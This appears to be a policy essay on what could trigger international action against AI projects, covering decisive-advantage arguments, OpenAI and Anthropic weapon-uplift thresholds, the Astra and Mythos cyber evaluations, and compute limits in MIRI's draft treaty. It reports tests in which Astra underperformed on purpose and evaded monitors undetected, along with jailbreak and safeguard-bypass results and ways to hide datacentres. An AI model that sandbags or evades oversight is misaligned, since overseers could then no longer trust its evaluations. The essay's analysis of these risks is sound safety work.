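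The attacker would have trouble knowing how well a disarming strike would work. Fearon points out that nobody can test one in the real world. An AI could simulate the strike a million times, but the simulations would contain any mistaken assumptions the attacker had made about where the submarines are, or about what a submarine captain does when the radio goes silent. The attacker might therefore not know whether its lead was decisive until it had tried to use it.

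Military power also requires more than a capable model. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* says that winning the AI race does not guarantee military or economic benefits, and that a country needs a "theory of victory" for using better AI to achieve its goals.

Experts disagree widely about the odds. Delaney thinks that a country which develops superintelligence alone has a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage afterwards. A commenter who had investigated the question put the chance below 10%, because undermining a rival's ability to retaliate is so hard. A small change to Fearon's model shows how much hangs on this. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched now, and by next year the rival will either have a decisive lead or be no stronger than before. With *d* at 0.9, an attack becomes worthwhile at these odds:

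| Cost of war | Chance of a decisive lead above which the state attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 25.9% |
| 3 | 44.4% |
| 4 or more | Never attacks |

Suppose two governments have the same intelligence about a rival's datacentres, and both believe the rival is about to reach superintelligence alone. The one advised by Delaney would attack at any cost up to 3, while the one advised by the commenter would not attack at any cost in the table.

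Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that a decisive advantage is possible. They list three things a rival might doubt: that such an advantage can exist, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, independently of the others, the combined chance is 12.5%, almost exactly the break-even point for the least damaging war in the table. Slightly more reassurance on any of the three would then be enough to keep the peace.

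The United States could try to provide that reassurance through restraint, for example by building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specified behaviour of its AI systems, or by making it very hard for itself to overpower a rival later. Patell and Guest admit that restraint is difficult to make credible in the worst case. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a state with overwhelming power, and that state's government may also change. Mazarr also proposes restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

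Reassurance can work because governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, fear that a rival is close to being able to launch one could lead to a preventive attack. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an anonymous proposal for a shared AI programme, argues that people will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight, so states that fear permanent subordination have an incentive to act before their rival reaches it.

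I think the case for treating "decisive" as unknowable in advance is strong, at least between nuclear powers.

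## Help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons as a trigger

Help with weapons is easier to check for than a decisive lead. Evaluators can test a model for it before anyone outside the company has access, while a decisive lead may be impossible to confirm until its owner tries to use it. Help with weapons has also led to action already. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, citing national security, and in September OpenAI declared that a model had reached the highest danger level in its own safety framework.

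### What uplift compares

Uplift is the chance of success that a model adds, so one that repeats a textbook gives none to somebody who owns the textbook. The number of people who might try matters too:

expected extra successes = people who try × (chance with the model − chance without it)

Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% for 1,000 novices, and from 20% to 30% for ten experts. Each group then has one more success on average, although the novices' chance doubled and the experts' rose by half. Saying that a model makes success "twice as likely" therefore means little without the starting chance and the number of people trying.

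Help for novices mainly increases the number of people who could carry out an attack that experts can already manage. Help for experts could also make the attack worse, since they can do the basic work themselves and would use the model for the parts they can't do. If nobody could make the weapon before, the chance of making it without the model is zero, so the increase can't be expressed as a ratio. To prove beyond doubt that the model makes such a weapon possible, an evaluator would need to have someone make it.

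The result also depends on which other tools the person has. For its lower biological and chemical threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the model with the tools available in 2021. If the comparison included every model already on the market, each new one might look harmless. Five successive models that each multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 relative to its predecessor would together multiply it by 5.4.

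The fixed baseline measures how much the available help has grown since 2021, but a government deciding whether to stop a project needs to know how much that project adds. If people can already download a model that gives the same help, stopping the new project achieves very little.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw their lines

OpenAI has two levels in each category:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
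|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production of a threat without people | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
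| Cyber, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | As for biology, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

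Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). OpenAI's levels follow much the same division but also depend on whom the model helps and how much of the work people still do. A model that could produce a known biological weapon by itself, given laboratory equipment, would reach OpenAI's Critical level even though the weapon isn't novel.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It describes much greater harm at the Critical biological level, where millions could die and society would have few defences. If any of these thresholds could justify intervention from abroad, it would presumably be a Critical one.

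*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, described the High cyber threshold as vague and raised the concern that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it automated their work. It also said the Critical cyber threshold sounded extremely high, but a model reached that threshold within seventeen months.

OpenAI had released its first model at the High cyber level in February 2026, about seven months before it declared one Critical. The High rating was therefore a leading indicator, and it gave far more warning than the 74 days in the earlier example. But nobody knew in February how long it would take to reach Critical. A government that treated High as the trigger would also have had to act against a series of ordinary commercial releases.

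### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of AI help for novices doing complex work in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

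The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen conversations, so the trial tested what they could do regardless of what their developers would have allowed. The second group's tools were also fairly close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, since they included search engines and videos but no chatbots.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The comparison is very weak because so few people succeeded, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance would require more than 400 people in each group.

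The other results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or made it more than two and a half times as likely. They put the chance of some benefit at about 85%. This analysis is more sensitive than the original comparison, but it is weaker evidence because they chose it after seeing the results.

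The trial is probably more informative about written tests than about later models. Models beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more were no more likely to grow cells successfully. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next, and that some manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration. An official who relied on the written tests could have concluded in 2025 that novices already had expert help, when in practice they had a modest advantage at most.

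OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that the company announced stronger safeguards in June 2025 because its models were nearing the High level for biology. The trial began that month and had not yet produced any results.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, users gain experience, and better software could guide a novice through the work. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the workflow into separate tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who can spot a model's errors and ask it better questions.

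Trials like this are also slow. This one took 237 days from the first session to publication, compared with the 30 days allowed for detection in the earlier example, and developers kept releasing new models throughout. Repeating the trial for each model would give governments fairly careful results, but only after developers had replaced the model tested.

### Attacks on a simulated network

Cyber capabilities are much easier to test, because evaluators can build a target and see whether the model breaks in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated corporate network that an attacker can fully take over in 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described Anthropic's new model as a step up in a field that was already advancing rapidly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts,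 according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos's result from a month earlier.

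With only ten attempts, the second version of Mythos would do this much better by luck nearly one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good. Its success on the other simulation makes luck a less likely explanation. AISI notes that its estimates can change substantially with later versions of the same model.

A 30% success rate is also more worrying if an attacker can try again, because five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But neither network had security staff or monitoring, and on a defended network an attacker might not get a second attempt. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI is building harder tests with active defences. The results so far show that these models can take over a weakly defended network, but not how they would do against a bank or an army.

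Strictly speaking, these tests don't measure uplift, because the model acts alone and nobody compares a human attacker's results with and without it. That matters less for OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns what a model can do without people. Results also depend on how much evaluators spend running the model. AISI plots completed steps against the amount of text the model processes, and newer models complete more steps for the same amount. A threshold would have to specify a budget, and a state's budget would be much larger than a criminal's.

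### Twenty-seven days from warning to release

Astra, OpenAI's next model, became the first real test of a declared trigger. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded, based on several days of evaluations and on experts' assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and said government agencies and safety organisations would test it.

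OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cited the early evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for urgency. Astra had no part in that attack. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success). It restarted that run on 28 August.

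On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of exploiting known software flaws. A perfect score shows only that the benchmark is too easy, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While attempting it, Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led tests, Astra found more unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

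OpenAI released Astra two days later. The first users were organisations in its Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The strongest cyber capabilities remained limited to a small group of testers.

In one respect the trigger worked well. The developer saw the danger before release, said so publicly while it was still unsure, and strengthened its safeguards. Few industries would announce that an unfinished product might be dangerous. These steps are the kind of early precaution that Karnofsky recommends.

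The threshold's main consequence, a halt to further development, had much less effect. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. By the time it called the model Critical, it had already decided that the safeguards were good enough for release, so there was little left to halt. OpenAI may well have acted in good faith, but a developer that chooses when to declare a threshold met can wait until it has finished its response.

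The Critical threshold also sounded more final in the original framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, took it to mean "do not train further", and ideally a return to an earlier version of the model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. A rival government would find it hard to rely on a threshold that the other side can change when it reaches it, even though experience with a rule can give honest reasons to revise it.

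The release came 27 days after the first public warning. A government that needed 44 days to decide and act, as in the earlier example, would have been ready on 20 September, 17 days too late. If detection took another 30 days, it would have been ready in late October. OpenAI's warning gave other governments time to ask questions and test their defences, but probably not to plan and carry out sabotage before the release.

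OpenAI can still withdraw Astra after release, because it runs the model on its own computers. The commentator who thought the Critical threshold very high also considered misuse of such models relatively low-stakes, because developers can withdraw them and would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happened. This argument is more persuasive for fraud or ordinary hacking than for a biological weapon, where the first sign of misuse might be an outbreak.

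### What outsiders had to take on trust

OpenAI's evidence is unusually detailed, but outsiders could check only part of it. OpenAI got its best results with the access it gives to approved security professionals, and the ordinary version of Astra refuses much of this work. A foreign intelligence service with a ChatGPT subscription would mostly be testing Astra's safeguards. It couldn't tell whether poor results meant that the model lacked the ability or that the safeguards had blocked it.

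OpenAI's safeguards have improved but are far from perfect. In its tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses filters outside the model and treats suspicious accounts more strictly, among other measures, so the real chance of getting useful help should be lower. Outsiders would have to attack the whole system to find out how much lower.

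A developer could also be wrong about its own model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when evaluators told Astra to underperform on purpose and evade the company's monitors, it could do so without being detected. In these tests, it was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than its predecessor overall, but the test results still cast doubt on any future claim that a model is below a threshold, though not on Astra's designation.

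OpenAI has since added more checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before each move from research to internal use to public release. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These reviews are all internal, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

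### How governments responded

None of OpenAI's posts about Astra's designation and release mentions a government order to delay or stop the model. OpenAI would probably have mentioned one, since its chief executive had openly complained about a similar request in June. No foreign government is known to have threatened action against the project.

The US government had intervened earlier that summer over models that their developers considered less dangerous or adequately protected. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

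The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration of the method, which uncovered a few minor, known software flaws that other available models could find without a bypass. Its argument was about uplift: it compared Fable with the other models an attacker could use and concluded that the bypass added nothing. It said that if governments recalled models on such grounds, they would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

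The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, referred to "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion, the usual worry in export control, means that goods end up with the wrong people. The order restricted who could use the models. Anthropic's research may have slowed because its foreign staff lost access, but Anthropic's account mentions no demand that it stop training or delete anything.

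In late June OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High, which is below its top threshold. There is no sign that the government restricted Astra, which crossed that threshold. Officials may have been satisfied by their early access to Astra or by its safeguards, but either way they were evidently not using OpenAI's threshold as their trigger.

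An executive order in early June set up a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

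Classified tests are harder for developers to train for and can draw on secret knowledge of real attacks. But if the threshold is secret, rivals get no warning of what will provoke a response, and other countries can't check whether Washington applies it to American companies.

### Restricting a model without stopping the project

When the danger is that the wrong person will use a model, a government can restrict who uses it. The June order took effect the day it arrived, far faster than any plan for sabotage could, and the government could reverse it when circumstances changed. Access controls also let the project keep helping defenders. OpenAI is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found in its test so that the software's maintainers can fix them. If somebody had destroyed the project, those flaws might have remained until another developer's model found them, perhaps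 for an attacker.

Terrorism with biological weapons threatens every government. If Chinese and American officials learned that an American model could help novices make such a weapon, both would want better safeguards on it. Since no government gains much by letting terrorists use the model, this danger is a promising subject for cooperation and gives rival states little reason to attack.

The size of the danger at the High level also weighs against sabotage. Suppose sabotage carried a 1% risk of starting a war that killed 100 million people. The expected death toll would be one million, a hundred times that of an attack that killed 10,000. Sabotage might then make sense if it lowered the chance of a pandemic that killed five million people by more than 20 percentage points. But a project would have to be extraordinarily reckless to add that much risk by itself, and milder measures would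 need to have failed before sabotage made sense.

Access controls do little to reassure a rival state that fears a cyber weapon because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, the developer's own government may want to use it. The CIA's director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" over models their countries relied on and wanted Europe to have its own AI. A rival with these worries is reacting to the balance of power, so the case for intervention depends on whether the lead in AI could become decisive.

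Access controls also fail if the model itself is the attacker. OpenAI lists unauthorised actions by the model as a second route to severe cyber harm and notes that this risk exists during development, before there are any users. Isolating and monitoring the model therefore matter more here than restricting which customers can use it. A project with a Critical model but no reliable containment could threaten outsiders without releasing anything.

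The last exception is a developer that publishes its weights or can't protect them from theft. A developer can test the model before publishing it, but afterwards a government that finds the danger intolerable can no longer restrict access to the model.

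## Computing power as an earlier trigger

The four main candidates all concern what AI systems can do, and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. The alternative is to watch for what a developer needs to build one: advanced chips, a datacentre, and a very large number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis proposed a trigger of this kind, with the line at chip factories or large concentrations of chips. He proposed it as a way for governments to deter the development of advanced AI altogether instead of waiting for its late stages.

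MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* grants that limits on capability would be better in principle than limits on computing power. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. Developers can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before they start it, so they are less likely to cross a computing limit by accident.

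How much warning a government gets depends on whether it watches chip production, datacentre construction or training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) suggests that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to build what a superintelligence requires. Large datacentres start operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction begins, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). A training run may last months, but on enough chips it can pass a low computing limit within hours.

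### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues don't propose dismantling the chips. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that lets datacentres keep running under supervision and sets these limits:

| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP in a training run | The developer must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
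| 10²³ FLOP of further training for an existing model | Ban |
| 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model | Ban |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | The chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI developers have used for training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. They would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit would struggle to complete a banned run.

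The ban would cover models well below the frontier. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times that much computing. MIRI doesn't think such models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wants a wide margin because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher would need. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have. It obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) still describes the November 2025 text.

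The European Union's AI Act also has a computing threshold, but crossing it brings duties instead of a ban. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and it can keep training in the meantime. A rough number is good enough for this purpose, because a company whose model is wrongly included only has to do some extra testing and paperwork. The same number would need a much stronger justification if crossing it led to sanctions or sabotage.

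### What an outsider can see

Very large datacentres are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the features that distinguish them in satellite images. A series of images also shows when builders clear the land, put roofs on and finish the work. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents the images as a useful independent check on public listings of datacentres, which vary in completeness and accuracy.

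Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) combines satellite images with permits, company announcements and sometimes drone or thermal photographs. Its estimates for November 2026 put these three sites at the top:

| Datacentre | Estimated power for computing | Range within a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 741–1,452 MW |
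| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | 589–1,154 MW |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a treaty set the trigger at 1,000 MW, an analyst using these figures could not be confident which of the three buildings had crossed it, even though they are among the most closely watched in the industry. A government with inspectors or stolen plans could make a better estimate, since Epoch AI's estimates are more reliable when it knows the number and type of chips.

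Smaller sites are harder to spot. A datacentre with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews ways to enforce AI agreements. It describes an earlier test in which a satellite classifier missed four datacentres, all of them below 10 MW. The smallest was apparently a university cluster, whose owner had no reason to hide it. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly a hundredth of the power of New Carlisle, but it is still enough for a great deal of training:

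| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | What would help foreign inspectors find the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Satellites, power supply, chip sales, site visits |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | The same, near the lower limit for satellites |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Chip sales, smuggling investigations, site visits; satellites a little |
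| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Chip sales, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers, site visits |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Chip sales, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers; site visits a little |

The times for 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods come from Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their maximum speed. The times for 10²⁶ FLOP are theirs multiplied by a hundred.

A government that needed 74 days to detect, decide and act, as in the earlier example, would be too late to stop a 10²⁴ FLOP run on any cluster larger than about 160 chips, so the start of a banned run is a poor trigger. To act in time, the government would have to find the chips before the run began, preferably while the owner was still assembling them.

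### Looking for sites that someone has hidden

Satellites are only one way to search. An H100 uses about 700 watts, similar to an average American home, so a big cluster needs substations and transmission lines. Its owner could bury the lines, but Scher and colleagues point out that digging would take a long time and be visible from above. The owner could also hide a cluster inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter to check that it hasn't been turned into a datacentre.

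Electricity records could narrow the search for datacentres. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that datacentres draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much more at some hours than at others. A foreign government would usually need the host country's help to get those records, but it can photograph a site from orbit without permission.

Chip sales are another source, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and their records show who bought them. Smuggling makes these records less useful. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for 10 to 100 sites of 10,000 chips each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also asking for records from the suppliers of the many other specialised parts in a datacentre. It warns that inspectors would still struggle to find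 datacentres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

States already have ways to detect underground construction, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using them to look for buried datacentres. No single detection method has to be perfect if the methods fail for different reasons. If satellites, chip records and whistleblowers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, together they would have an 88% chance. But a state that hides a site carefully will try to defeat all three at once, so the real figure would probably be lower. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that concealment can suppress the signs that satellites and power monitors rely on, but doesn't estimate how much concealment it would take to defeat them.

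### Seeing a building and knowing what runs in it

An analyst can often tell from images whether a datacentre is in use. A satellite image of Meta's Eagle Mountain site showed cars at the entrances and coloured streaks left by moving cooling fans. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats these as strong evidence that two buildings were running. Infrared images can help too, because a working datacentre stays within a narrow range of temperatures all day.

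None of this reveals what the chips are doing. Satellites are unlikely even to distinguish AI datacentres from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that, even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". A datacentre's user may not be its owner. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 datacentre and its competitor Anthropic as the user. One site can also run many jobs at once, so even knowing the user would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

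Inspectors at a datacentre would still have to find out what it was running. Under MIRI's draft, they would see the training code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP and check that it used only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. Tamper-resistant chips that report their own use might take two to five years to develop. A government can therefore check a trigger based on buildings without its rival's cooperation, but it needs inspectors or spies to check one based on training runs.

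### How a fixed limit ages

A limit on training compute gets weaker as developers find ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the efficiency of training improves by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

computing needed = original computing / *r*ᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a rate of about three times a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. MIRI says that more recent data suggest a much faster trend. The table compares that rate with two higher ones:

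| Yearly improvement | Computing needed after two years for a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips needed after two years to do the work of 100,000 | Time until a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11,100 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 2,800 | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP | 390 | 1.7 years |

After two years at the slowest rate, a project that now needs 100,000 chips would still be just large enough for satellites to find. At the other two rates, it would be too small. At the sixteenfold rate, a model that the draft treaty bans today would fall below even the reporting limit in under two years.

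Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Steady progress would give governments time to lower the limits, but a jump might give them none, especially if the developer kept it secret. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

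More efficient chips add to the problem. Satellites detect heat and cooling equipment, so their ability to spot a site depends on how much power it uses rather than how many operations it can perform. If chips became twice as efficient, a 10 MW site could hide the equivalent of 20,000 H100s instead of 10,000.

Limits on datacentre size also become too strict over time, as they catch more and more ordinary sites. The computing capacity of the largest datacentre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a limit set just above the capacity of today's largest site would be less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest site two years later. A government would have to either object to much of the industry or keep raising the limit, which would allow the growth it had meant to prevent.

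Scher and colleagues respond to the ageing problem by proposing to ban the research that causes it, including work on more efficient training methods. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think that without a ban even consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Verifying the ban would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. A research ban therefore lacks much of the appeal of a physical trigger, because satellites can't detect algorithms. The chip limits could still delay dangerous AI, but for how long would depend on how well governments policed the research.

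### Computing spent on running a model

A training limit doesn't count the computing used to run a finished model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data, while running the model takes about two per weight for each token it processes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens would therefore take about 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same amount of computing, the finished model could write 5 trillion tokens, enough for about 1,600 agents to each write 100 tokens a second for a year.

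This matters because a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer, as in the cyber tests where models completed more steps when they processed more text. A large population of agents could also do AI research and discover better training methods, which would make the limit outdated sooner.

Scher and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They write that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models, which would require more intrusive monitoring. They want a treaty in force before then. Little of that time seems to remain, since thousands of agents were already doing research at Anthropic according to the company figures from August 2026. Their draft treaty would also let people keep using existing models, including some that today's research agents run on.

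### Arnold's four observability problems

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that chips and buildings are the right things to watch in the first place. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he identifies four problems with the monitoring that MAIM requires:

- Computing power, chips and datacentres may be poor guides to progress, because better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient learning from data can matter just as much.
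- Progress may come in bursts, too fast for a rival to notice and respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, may contribute to a superintelligence, which would stretch intelligence services thin.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, partly because watching a rival's progress looks much like stealing its technology.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built in January 2025 with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American companies used for their frontier models. It surprised senior policymakers in two American administrations, which suggests that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. He fears that analysts who track a rival's chips could similarly fail to notice that it was approaching superintelligence.

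R1 is good evidence against watching only the largest sites. A cluster of a thousand H100-equivalents could have done its roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in about 47 days, and satellites would probably have missed a cluster that small. The EU's presumption, which starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, would not have covered R1 either. But R1's training compute was well above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the example is weaker evidence against low limits than against high ones. R1 also narrowed the gap with the best American models, which is less alarming to a rival than opening a new gap would be.

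A trigger based on buildings is less vulnerable to Arnold's other three problems. A laboratory may make a discovery overnight, but if it needs more chips to exploit the discovery, it has to wait for them. If it already has enough chips, the discovery still comes without warning. There are many laboratories, but Scher and colleagues say that the vast majority of AI chips are in relatively few facilities. That would change if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites. A government can also watch buildings by satellite, without recruiting anyone inside its rival's companies.

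Arnold is also concerned about false alarms. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. More satellites wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the officials would already have seen the chips and misjudged their purpose. He recommends tracking algorithms, talent and energy as well, and agreeing on clear thresholds for action.

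### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

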